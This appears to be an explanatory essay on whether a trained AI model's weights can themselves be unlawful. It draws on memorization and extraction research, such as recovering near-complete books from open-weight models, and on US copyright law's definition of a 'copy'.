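# Can an AI model itself be illegal, apart from what it produces?

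## What a trained model is, and how a thing can be unlawful

A trained AI model is a computer file that holds a very large set of numbers. Most law that touches AI deals with what people do with such a file, such as using it to write text they publish or to commit fraud. A separate question is whether the file itself can be unlawful to make, keep, copy or pass on, whatever anyone later does with it. This question is fairly new, and it comes up in copyright, data protection, criminal law and export control. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI, most of them about training and a growing number about outputs. (Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented the defendants in some of them.) Courts paid little attention to the model itself, as distinct from its training and outputs,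 until November 2025, when a Munich court found copies of song lyrics inside one model and a London court held that another was not an infringing copy of a photo agency's pictures.

Under an artifact theory, the model itself is unlawful or restricted, whether or not it has produced any output. Under an output theory, a legal wrong occurs only when the model produces or does something. Choosing between them requires knowing what is in the model file and how it got there.

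### How training makes the file

A developer starts with an architecture, which is a plan for how the numbers combine. Nearly all current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected computing nodes. Each number, or weight, sets how strongly one node influences another. At first the weights are more or less random and the model produces gibberish.

A language model processes its training text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then calculates a "loss", which measures the model's error and is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text is "once upon a time" and the model gave "time" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The program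 then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. One step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size.

This process repeats an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage of training that runs through billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then adjust the same weights further in "post-training", for instance by rewarding the outputs they want. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

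Training produces a surprisingly small file. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot described its Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), as the largest model that anyone can download. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. The file doesn't include the training dataset, which can be much larger. Lemley and Cooper quote a former head of Stability AI as saying that the company's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on about 100 terabytes of pictures, which produced a file of two to four gigabytes. A file that small can't hold every picture, but it could still hold some of them. Researchers say a model has memorized a training item when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that item.

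To find out what a model has retained, researchers have to run it and look at what it produces, because nobody can tell by reading its numbers. With a text file, one can point to the ones and zeros that make up a given page. Lemley and Cooper explain that this generally isn't possible with a model, and that even the people who build models typically don't know what one has retained or where.

### Running it

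A short program runs the model. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the process as two functions. The model, f<sub>θ</sub>, takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure, g<sub>φ</sub>, uses those probabilities to pick one token. The program adds that token to the sequence and repeats both steps until the answer is long enough.

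The subscripts matter for the law. The weights θ are the file. Whoever runs the model supplies the prompt and the settings φ, such as the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of token is. If the sampling rule always takes the most likely token, the same prompt gives the same output every time, at least on the same hardware. Most rules draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next, and the file determines how often each happens.

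An output therefore depends on the file, the settings and the prompt together. Some defendants and commentators infer that any copying must happen when a user prompts the model, and that the model itself is a neutral tool. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject this inference, arguing that a memorized work is in the model from training onwards and a prompt only brings it out.

### The model and the system around it

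People who chat with an AI are usually using a system built around one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found that the boundary between models and systems is poorly defined. It proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them, and that the system adds everything else, including the interface. By that definition, the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot and any database the chatbot consults are part of the system. Filters on inputs and outputs are a borderline case, because some of them are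 small trained models themselves. The EU AI Act, as collected in *AI Act Documents*, similarly says that models are essential components of systems but become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

This distinction has already decided a criminal case. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developer of the system rather than the underlying model, because components the developer had added led it to give obscene replies. The same model might not have produced obscene material in another app.

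Developers release models in two ways. Closed weights stay on the servers of the developer or its partners, and customers send prompts and receive answers. Open weights can be downloaded by anyone. *Kimi K3正式开源* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Moonshot had published the Kimi K3 weights under a licence for others to run and develop further. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October the French company Mistral put a model of that size on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Whoever downloads the weights gets the model without the developer's surrounding system or any filters in it. The downloader also learns little about how the model was made. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its training data that the standard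 definition of open-source AI requires.

### Four grounds for condemning a thing

The law treated some objects as unlawful long before AI models existed, for several quite different reasons. No statute lists these reasons together, but four cover most cases.

A pirated DVD offends because of its contents. Wipe the disc and the objection disappears.

A thing can also be unlawful because of its origin. Customs officers may turn away a shirt sewn by forced labour even if it is identical to one from a decent factory. Altering the shirt would not help, because the objection is to how it was made.

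Some things are unlawful because of their purpose, which can mean either what the thing was designed for or what the person holding it intends to do. A plate for printing counterfeit banknotes has hardly any other use. A crowbar has many, and burglary laws tend to cover it only when someone carries it intending to break in. What a statute prohibits therefore depends a good deal on which meaning of "purpose" applies.

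The law can also restrict a thing because of what it is capable of doing. Governments control pumps built for uranium enrichment plants, even when the maker and buyer are respectable, because of what someone else could do with them. They rarely ban such items outright. A controlled item is usually lawful to hold but needs a licence for export or transfer, whereas it is an offence merely to possess contraband.

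### Making, possessing, copying, distributing, exporting, using

Calling a thing illegal means that the law forbids some act involving it, such as making, possessing, copying, distributing, exporting or using it. A rule against one of these acts may not cover the others. An export control, for example, doesn't restrict use within the country. US copyright law gives the copyright owner control over copying a work, adapting it and distributing copies to the public, among other acts, but not over merely possessing a copy.

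With model weights, a single action can involve more than one of these acts. Distributing weights means copying them, because a developer who sends someone a model keeps the original, whereas a shop that sells a DVD gives up the disc. Publishing weights on a public download page may also be a form of export, because people abroad can download them immediately.

Three rules about copying come up often. The reproduction right, listed first in the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, is the copyright owner's exclusive right to copy a work or let others copy it. Fair use, under *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)* (2022), is the American rule that some uses of a work, for purposes such as criticism, teaching or research, do not infringe copyright. Courts decide case by case by weighing a set of factors. The EU's text and data mining exception, in *Directive (EU) 2019/790*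 (2019) under the heading *Measures to Adapt Exceptions and Limitations to the Digital and Cross-Border Environment*, allows people to copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not expressly reserved that use.

### Four models in a safe

Suppose a developer finishes training a model, locks the only copy of the weights in a safe and never runs the model. The model is not unlawful under an output theory, because it will never produce an output, but it could still be unlawful under an artifact theory, depending on which model it is.

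**Model A** can recite a novel. Lemley and Cooper found a real example in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got back a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, a 99.2% match. Such a model would be unlawful because of what it contains. Lemley and Cooper point out that if the weights count as a copy of the novel, making the model was an infringement, and so is every later download, even if the model never outputs a word of the book. Fair use might still excuse the copying. Keeping the model in a safe makes no difference to whether it infringes, because the infringement would have been complete when training ended. It does make the infringement hard to prove, since somebody would have to take the drive out and run the model to show that the novel is there.

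**Model B** learned from pirated books and can recite none of them. If it also holds no copy of any of them, the only remaining objection is to its origin. The developer may well be liable for having copied the books, but that copying involved other files, and it takes a further argument to show that it makes the model itself unlawful. Sun and colleagues would include training data in the scope of the model because the data shapes the parameters. That fits poorly with their own definition, since the data is neither a parameter nor part of the architecture and doesn't come with the model file.

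The same model can be Model A for one author and look like Model B to another. Llama's training data also included Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. When Lemley and Cooper tried the same procedure on that book, with prompts of various lengths, they got passable imitation but no near-verbatim text. The result shows only that Llama looks like Model B to Kadrey, because failing to extract the text doesn't prove that the model doesn't contain it.

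**Model C** was trained lawfully and gives expert help with weapons. Its contents are also lawful, and its makers wanted a good general assistant, so its capability is the only remaining ground for making it unlawful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. If Model C were kept locked in a safe, it would break no rule on export or distribution. Only a rule against making or holding such a model could apply, and that rule would have to be updated as models improve. Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

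**Model D** is an image generator that someone has adapted specifically to make child abuse images. A model can be adapted with little computation by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, called an adapter, that modifies their effect. Sun and colleagues count an adapter as part of the model it attaches to. The base model may be lawful and used by many other people for ordinary pictures. It may also be able to produce similar images if someone pushes it hard enough, so capability alone does not distinguish it from Model D. The two differ in purpose, and Model D's purpose lies in its design as well as in its owner's mind. Whether Model D is unlawful while it sits in the safe depends on whether the legislature has made it an offence to possess such a tool. If it has, the drive is contraband, and its owner commits the offence by keeping it there.

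## What memorization research shows about the contents of weights

The four models in the safe came with labels. With a real model, it takes experiments to find out whether it holds a novel, like Model A, or only learned from one, like Model B, because nobody can tell by inspecting the weights. Computer scientists worried about leaks of private information, and mostly for that reason they were running these experiments well before copyright lawyers took an interest. Lawyers on both sides now regularly cite the results and tend to oversimplify them.

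### What counts as memorization

Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorization for lawyers in four parts. The text has to come from the model, which excludes anything a user typed in and got back. The copy has to be exact or nearly so, which excludes new sentences in a novelist's style. It has to cover a substantial portion of the item, so a stock phrase such as "I mean, it was dark, but" is too short to count. And it has to match that particular item, which excludes whatever a model has learned from many items at once. Their example of this last exclusion is a set of pictures that a user got from ChatGPT, showing Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is easy to recognise, which might matter in a copyright suit, but there was no such photograph for the model to memorize. The model combined what it had learned about Darth Vader and about bicycle accidents.

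Learning is therefore the broader term, and memorization is one of its possible results. Reconstruction means recovering memorized material by any method, including those not yet invented. Regurgitation means that the model outputs a near-exact copy of that material, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that the user was trying to produce.

A model can memorize text that it never outputs. Google's database of scanned books is roughly similar. It holds complete pages, but Google shows users only snippets and permanently withholds one page in every ten. A filter on a chatbot likewise changes what users see but not the weights. Memorized text is also in the weights before anyone discovers it. OpenAI claimed to have trained ChatGPT's models to avoid memorization, but researchers at Google DeepMind later extracted a good deal of training text from one of them. Cooper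 and Grimmelmann conclude that the text had been there all along. They compare it to the writing on the scrolls that Vesuvius buried in AD 79, which was there for centuries before anyone found a way to read it.

### How to measure it

The usual test for memorization takes 100 tokens from a training text, gives the model the first 50 as a prompt and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Fifty tokens is longer than a typical English sentence. In the simplest version, the model always outputs the most likely next token, so each passage gets a yes or no. This misses many memorized passages, because people usually run models with some randomness, and a passage that doesn't appear on the first try may appear on the tenth. Newer studies calculate the probability that the model will produce the passage.

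That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Small differences in the token probabilities greatly change p, the probability that the model generates the whole passage. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, p is about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, p is only about 0.005, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion.

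If each try has probability p of producing the passage, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every try fails. For the passage with a probability of 0.9 per token, about 135 tries give a 50% chance of seeing it, and about 580 give a 95% chance.

Researchers who have the weights can skip these tries by running the real passage through the model once and reading off the probability it gave each next token. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model and have to judge by its output.

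### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this method to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that Meta and others had used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. In each book they tested a 100-token stretch starting at every tenth character, which made about 27,000 stretches for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which is equivalent to about 87% per token. A book's "coverage" is the share of its characters that fall in at least one extracted passage.

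On average, the models had memorized very little. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which generally memorized the most, had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But the amount varied enormously between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and about 49% of *The Alchemist*, but less than 2% of most of the 200 books.

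The table below uses stricter thresholds. It gives the coverage of two books in three models, counting only passages that reach the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
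| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Larger models usually memorize more, but models of similar size can differ widely. Llama 1 65B, which is nearly as big as Llama 3.1 70B, memorized far less of *Harry Potter*. Two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had coverage of only 3.9% and 5.8% for *The Alchemist*.

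Nobody fully understands why a model memorizes one text and not another, but repetition in the training data is one known cause. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that people have copied widely online. A developer can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training, and so is partly responsible for what ends up in the weights.

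The length of the prompt matters too. Coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights were the same in both tests, so the first test missed most of the text that the second one found. Figures like these are minimum estimates of how much a model has memorized. Requiring an exact match lowers them further, since a passage with one changed comma counts as a failure.

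Fifty-token pieces don't add up to a readable book, and rebuilding a novel from them would require already having half of its text. The researchers used a different procedure to produce the near-complete *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", had it generate 50 tokens at a time, and fed its output back in as the next prompt. They also inserted chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. After 3,000 tokens the opening words had dropped out of the prompt, and apart from those headings the model was continuing only from its own text. Lemley and Cooper report that the same code produced hundreds of pages of *1984* from the novel's first sentence. Most of the books that the researchers tested are nothing like these extreme cases.

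### Ruling out guesses and leading prompts

A model can produce text that matches its training data without having memorized it. A capable model can guess the end of a predictable sentence, and a prompt can give the answer away. Researchers can control for both by running the same test on comparable text that the model can't have seen.

In the book study, Cooper and colleagues ran two kinds of control test. First, they tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the training data. In one of these books, a novel, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion probability of being reproduced, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Second, they tested Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 reproduced text in only four small areas of the book, all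 well-known quotations from sources such as the King James Bible.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned such checks into a rule: a passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than matched, unseen text would explain. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from afterwards. When the model had to continue a passage for ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only success among the later passages was on text the model had in fact seen. Short matches are therefore poor evidence of memorization, although quite a few published studies rely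 on them.

Leading prompts also need to be tested on text that wasn't in the training data. A chatbot asked to repeat a paragraph will do so whether or not it was trained on it, and when the researchers tried this on 3,000 passages of each kind, the success rates were equal. In a less obvious case, a computer searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. The inventors of this method treated success as a sign of memorization, and it works on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues found that it works just as well for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

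Good controls are sometimes hard to find. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the natural control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is in any large model's training data, so the researchers had to remove the quotations. Sherlock Holmes has no proper control because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and there are no new stories by him to use.

Controls can also show that a model has memorized more than the earlier tests suggested. For four books, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as the control and set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave to any of the control's own prose. In Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 tries per passage would extract only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% if small variations count.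 A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing, which at a thousand tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers call all of the 68.5% memorized, and reserve "extractably memorized" for the part that someone could realistically extract.

This is hard to reconcile with Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which requires that someone can reconstruct the text. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens still works out to about 38% per correct token, so the weights have clearly retained something about the passage. Whether that is enough to reconstruct the passage depends on how much help is allowed. Anyone basing a legal theory on what a model contains would have to choose between 68.5% and 12.3%, or justify another figure.

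### Why a model can hold some works and not all

Other research measures how much information fits into a model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no grammar or meaning to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Their information content is also known exactly. A string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers measured memorization by calculating how many fewer bits it takes to write down the strings with the help of the model's predictions. As they added more strings to the training data, the total number of bits memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter.

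Allen-Zhu and Li had arrived at about 2 bits per parameter in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), using invented facts instead of random strings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a real model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves about one bit for every 500 tokens, so the model could memorize at most a small fraction of the data.

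A small fraction of the model's capacity could still hold many books. Suppose general knowledge of English lets the model give each correct token of a novel a probability of one in eight. Storing the exact text then takes three more bits per token, or 300,000 bits for a novel of 100,000 tokens. A hundredth of the model's capacity would hold more than 900 such novels.

This arithmetic is rough, and Lemley and Cooper warn that the 3.6-bit figure comes from small models under special conditions and may not carry over to commercial ones. The figure is also only a limit on the total a model can store, so we can't tell from it whether the model contains any particular book. Capacity can differ between copies of a model, too. People often shrink a model to run it on cheaper hardware, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, storing each parameter in only four bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.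 A shrunken copy may therefore hold less of a book than the original.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text, and the result seems to favour AI developers. Once there was enough training text, the models completed passages from it hardly more often than passages they hadn't been trained on, so guessing explained all the remaining successes. But the researchers had first removed every duplicate. Companies don't remove duplicates that thoroughly, and a popular novel appears in many places online, in whole or in part, so this result is consistent with the one for *Harry Potter*.

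### Pictures and commercial chatbots

Image generators can memorize too. The common type, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. Different noise should lead to different pictures, so near-identical results suggest memorization. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, applied this test to an early version of Stable Diffusion. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images (175 million pictures in all) and looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. From Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, they recovered more than a hundred near-copies of training images, including company logos and photographs of individual people. The photographs of people also raise a question for data protection law. The best-known shows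 Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, and Stable Diffusion reproduced it from little more than her name.

About a hundred images is a tiny yield from so many attempts, especially since the researchers had started with the images the model was most likely to have memorized. But Stable Diffusion had only 890 million parameters for 160 million training images, or fewer than six per image.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their weights are closed and other software surrounds the model. Researchers have still extracted text of copyrighted books from them. Lemley and Cooper describe work from January 2026 that did this with four companies' systems, in some cases in enormous amounts, despite content filters. The difficulty varied a good deal between systems. The companies have since replaced those models, so the results don't show how much current ones have memorized, but they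 do show that a model with a content filter can still have copyrighted text in its weights.

### Does extraction prove that a model stores a copy?

Hardly anyone disputes that weights hold information about the training data. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that extracting a text from a model does not show that the model holds a copy of it. Their argument is partly about the legal meaning of "copy" and partly technical.

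The technical question is how much the person extracting the text already knows. A PDF reader can open a file without any prior information about its contents. People who extract text from a model usually have that text already. In the book study, the researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages from the novel. Haviv and colleagues compare this to using background knowledge to rebuild a deleted file on a hard drive, where success doesn't show that the drive still held an intact copy. They also mention an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key, which contains as much information as the readable version but arguably isn't a copy of anything. Their last comparison is with scientists who use a brain scan to reconstruct what a person was looking at. The scan carries information about the picture, but the reconstruction software has already learned what pictures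 look like and fills in the gaps.

The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar point as a joke. He wrote that with a precise enough way of measuring a toothpick and translating the result, one could read that day's *New York Times* off it, so the paper should sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the toothpick would yield any other text just as well, which shows that all the information is in the instructions for measuring it. If a prompt supplied the text in the same way, a model would produce books it wasn't trained on as readily as *Harry Potter*, and the controls show that it doesn't.

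Lemley and Cooper also hold that a prompt only brings out what is already in the model. In reply to Haviv and colleagues, they say they think the brain-scan comparison fails because a second system produces the picture in a brain scan, whereas in extraction the model under test generates the text itself.

The help a user must give to extract a passage from a model ranges from trivial to substantial, and it can be measured. If the model gives a passage probability p, the user must supply about −log₂ p bits of guidance beyond the prompt to be certain of getting it. A 50-token passage takes less than one bit if each token has probability 0.99, and about eight bits if each has probability 0.9. A passage of the same length with an overall probability of 10⁻²¹ takes about 70 bits. Spelling out 50 tokens of ordinary prose takes 150 bits, assuming three bits a token, so the user would be supplying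 nearly half of the information in that last passage.

The objection is therefore weak against the *Harry Potter* result. The researchers used standard software and the book's opening line, and the model produced the rest. Even if the weights are like an encrypted file and the opening line is the key, anyone can look up that key. Haviv and colleagues accept that a model can in principle contain copies, and they call for a neutral test that works like a PDF reader and can't fill gaps from prior knowledge. The *Harry Potter* procedure comes close to such a test. Their objection is much stronger against the least probable parts of *The Da Vinci Code*, which nobody could extract from Llama without already having the book.

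Haviv and colleagues also want researchers to report what prior knowledge a test used, whether the result holds across different prompts, and whether similar output would have appeared without access to the work. Researchers can largely answer the last question with matched controls. The prior knowledge can easily be left out in court, where an expert may testify that a model reproduced a passage without saying whether the prompt contained six tokens of the book or 800.

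## Are weights a copy of the works they can reproduce?

When Llama 3.1 70B continues the opening line of *Harry Potter* to the end of the book, the text has to come from the weights. Whether that makes the weights a "copy" of the book under US law depends on a definition that Congress wrote in 1976 without model weights in mind.

### The argument from the statute

Section 101 of the Copyright Act defines copies as "material objects", other than sound recordings, "in which a work is fixed by any method now known or later developed". People must be able to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from the object, either directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". A work is fixed when its embodiment is "sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration".

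The argument that some models are copies has three premises. A copy is a material object in which a work is fixed. It is enough that someone can perceive or reproduce the work with the help of a machine. And some weights allow people to do this with some works. If all three are true, those weights are a copy of those works. (Strictly speaking, the copy is the drive or chip that holds the weights, because a list of numbers isn't a material object.)

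Cooper and Grimmelmann accept this argument. They read the definition as functional, so an object is a copy if someone can recover enough of the work from it, however the object stores it. A Blu-ray disc of *Barbie* is a copy because a player can show the film. If the owner transfers the film to a solid-state drive, in another format and at a lower resolution, the drive is a copy too, and it can be a copy of *Oppenheimer* at the same time. Nobody could see a picture by reading a model's weights, but the same is true of the bytes of a JPEG.

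In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court held that perforated player-piano rolls were not infringing copies of the music, because they were parts of a machine and nobody read them like sheet music. Congress brought the rolls under copyright the next year, and the present Act's words about machines and devices continue that policy. This history makes it hard to argue that weights can't be a copy merely because people can't read them.

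Cooper and Grimmelmann don't claim that every such copy is unlawful. A model may have memorized Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, their example of a public-domain work, or an alphabetical list of the fifty states, which nobody owns. The developer may also have a licence or a fair use defence.

The exact words of the statute can't settle the question on their own either, because the definition of "fixed" is defective. Under section 101, a work is fixed only when someone embodies it "by or under the authority of the author". Lemley and Cooper point out that, read literally, this means a pirated DVD isn't a copy and nobody can ever infringe by copying. Courts have ignored the problem. Because the text is incoherent, Lemley and Cooper think courts may also have to consider the law's purpose.

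### Compressed files, master tapes and video recorders

People who think that models are copies often compare them to compressed files. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) describes training as the compression program, the weights as the compressed file and the prompt as a key for decoding it. Its example is Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. After "Colorless", Llama 3 70B gives "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and it gives each of the remaining words more than 0.9. Knowing English wouldn't lead anyone to expect those words, so the model must have retained the sentence.

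Comparing a model to a ZIP file works for particular texts but not for the training data as a whole. A ZIP file gives back everything that went into it, whereas a model is far too small to hold all its training text word for word. Franceschelli and colleagues themselves think the weights are more likely a derivative work than a copy, because a model's output usually differs from its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann borrow the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, but add that some parts of the picture are sharp. The argument that weights are a copy concerns only those sharp parts, the texts a model can reproduce, so it is no defence that the rest of the model isn't a copy.

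In practice, a JPEG is easier to inspect than a model. Any viewer will open a JPEG, and a computer can list all the pictures on a drive. A model has no index from which to list the works it has memorized. That makes infringement hard to discover, but section 101 does not require a copy to be easy to find.

A better textual objection comes from section 503 of the Act, on seizing and destroying infringing material. It lists copies separately from plates, moulds, master tapes, film negatives and other articles used to make copies, and a model might belong only in the second group. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the two groups must overlap, since a film negative meets the definition of a copy and nobody could escape liability by selling the negative of a stolen photograph instead of a print. They seem to be right about negatives, but they still need the third premise to show that a model is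 like one.

AI companies prefer to compare a model to a video recorder. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for what its customers taped, because its recorders had substantial lawful uses. Microsoft used the comparison against the *New York Times*, which sued it and OpenAI in December 2023 over articles that ChatGPT could recite. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that Sony copied nothing itself and that the case was about its responsibility for other people's copying. A developer whose model is a copy has done the copying, and liability for that doesn't depend on intent or on what else the model can do. Here they assume that the model is a copy, so their answer can't help prove that it is one. But they also note that a recorder works the same way for every programme, whereas a model can recite some works and not others. This difference is evidence that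 the model contains copies, because only something in the file could explain it.

### How often is often enough?

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the word "can", because a model may produce a memorized passage on some runs and not on others. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model counts as a copy only if the probability of producing the passage is high enough to rule out coincidence. They reject the reading on which any probability above zero is enough, since the user can keep trying. A monkey at a typewriter also has some chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities*, they point out, and neither the monkey nor the typewriter contains the novel. They cite an average of 127 characters for a 50-token passage, and a monkey with 30 keys would type a given passage of that length about once in 10¹⁸⁸ attempts.

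Above that level, they don't think unreliability matters. In their example, a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise plays nothing still contains the record. The example is persuasive partly because anyone can open a jukebox and look, which nobody can do with weights. Their remarks on temperature, the setting that controls randomness, are more useful. A user can raise it until a model produces only gibberish, then lower it to get the novel again, without altering the file.

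Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, because its weights amount to stored instructions for producing the book, much like a stored computer program. If extracting a work takes thousands of attempts, they compare the weights to a set of ingredients. Computer scientists would still say that the model has memorized the work, but a court would probably find no copy fixed in it.

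They picture the model as an enormous tree that branches at every token. One path through the tree is the text of the novel. If the file stores that path, it seems to store all the others too, so a file small enough for one computer would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Microsoft Word can also be made to produce any novel, but nobody thinks it contains them all, because the user has to type them in.

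Video games fall in between. In the 1980s, courts held that the sights and sounds of arcade games were fixed even though no two plays were the same, because so many of them recurred in each play. *No Man's Sky* is a harder case, since it generates new planets, partly at random, as the player reaches them. No court has ruled on such a game, but Lemley and Cooper expect a court would say the planets don't exist in the game until someone visits them.

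The tree argument is weaker than it looks, as Lemley and Cooper partly concede. Suppose a model produces a memorized passage once in a thousand tries, and each of the other 999 outputs had a probability of only one in a hundred million. The memorized passage is then 100,000 times as likely as any of the others, so a court could treat it as stored without treating the others as stored too.

The number of tries also depends on how the user runs the model. Suppose that each correct token of such a passage is the most likely one. A user who lets the program choose at random will see the passage about once in a thousand runs, while a user who tells it always to take the most likely token will get the passage from the same file on every run. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that a deterministic search can often recover text at this level of probability. Their doubts are about cases where such a search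 fails and only repeated sampling works.

Applying their test therefore requires deciding which software the user may have. If the user may have the best software available, a model could become a copy of a novel when someone publishes a better search method, even though no weight has changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that whether a model is a copy may change as extraction research advances. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, the model was a copy all along and the new method only reveals it. This view fits the statute's phrase "now known or later developed" better, but it means that developers can almost never be sure that a model is not a copy of something.

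### When the user supplies part of the text

A long prompt raises another difficulty, because the user then supplies part of the work's text. The *Times* prompted ChatGPT with anything from one sentence to several paragraphs of an article, and OpenAI complained that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts to get the rest. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the rest was not in the prompt, so it must have come from the model. Haviv and colleagues think this overlooks the user's role in starting the process and choosing the prompt. They argue that courts dealing with earlier digital files asked whether people could retrieve the work, and did not treat the presence of information alone as enough.

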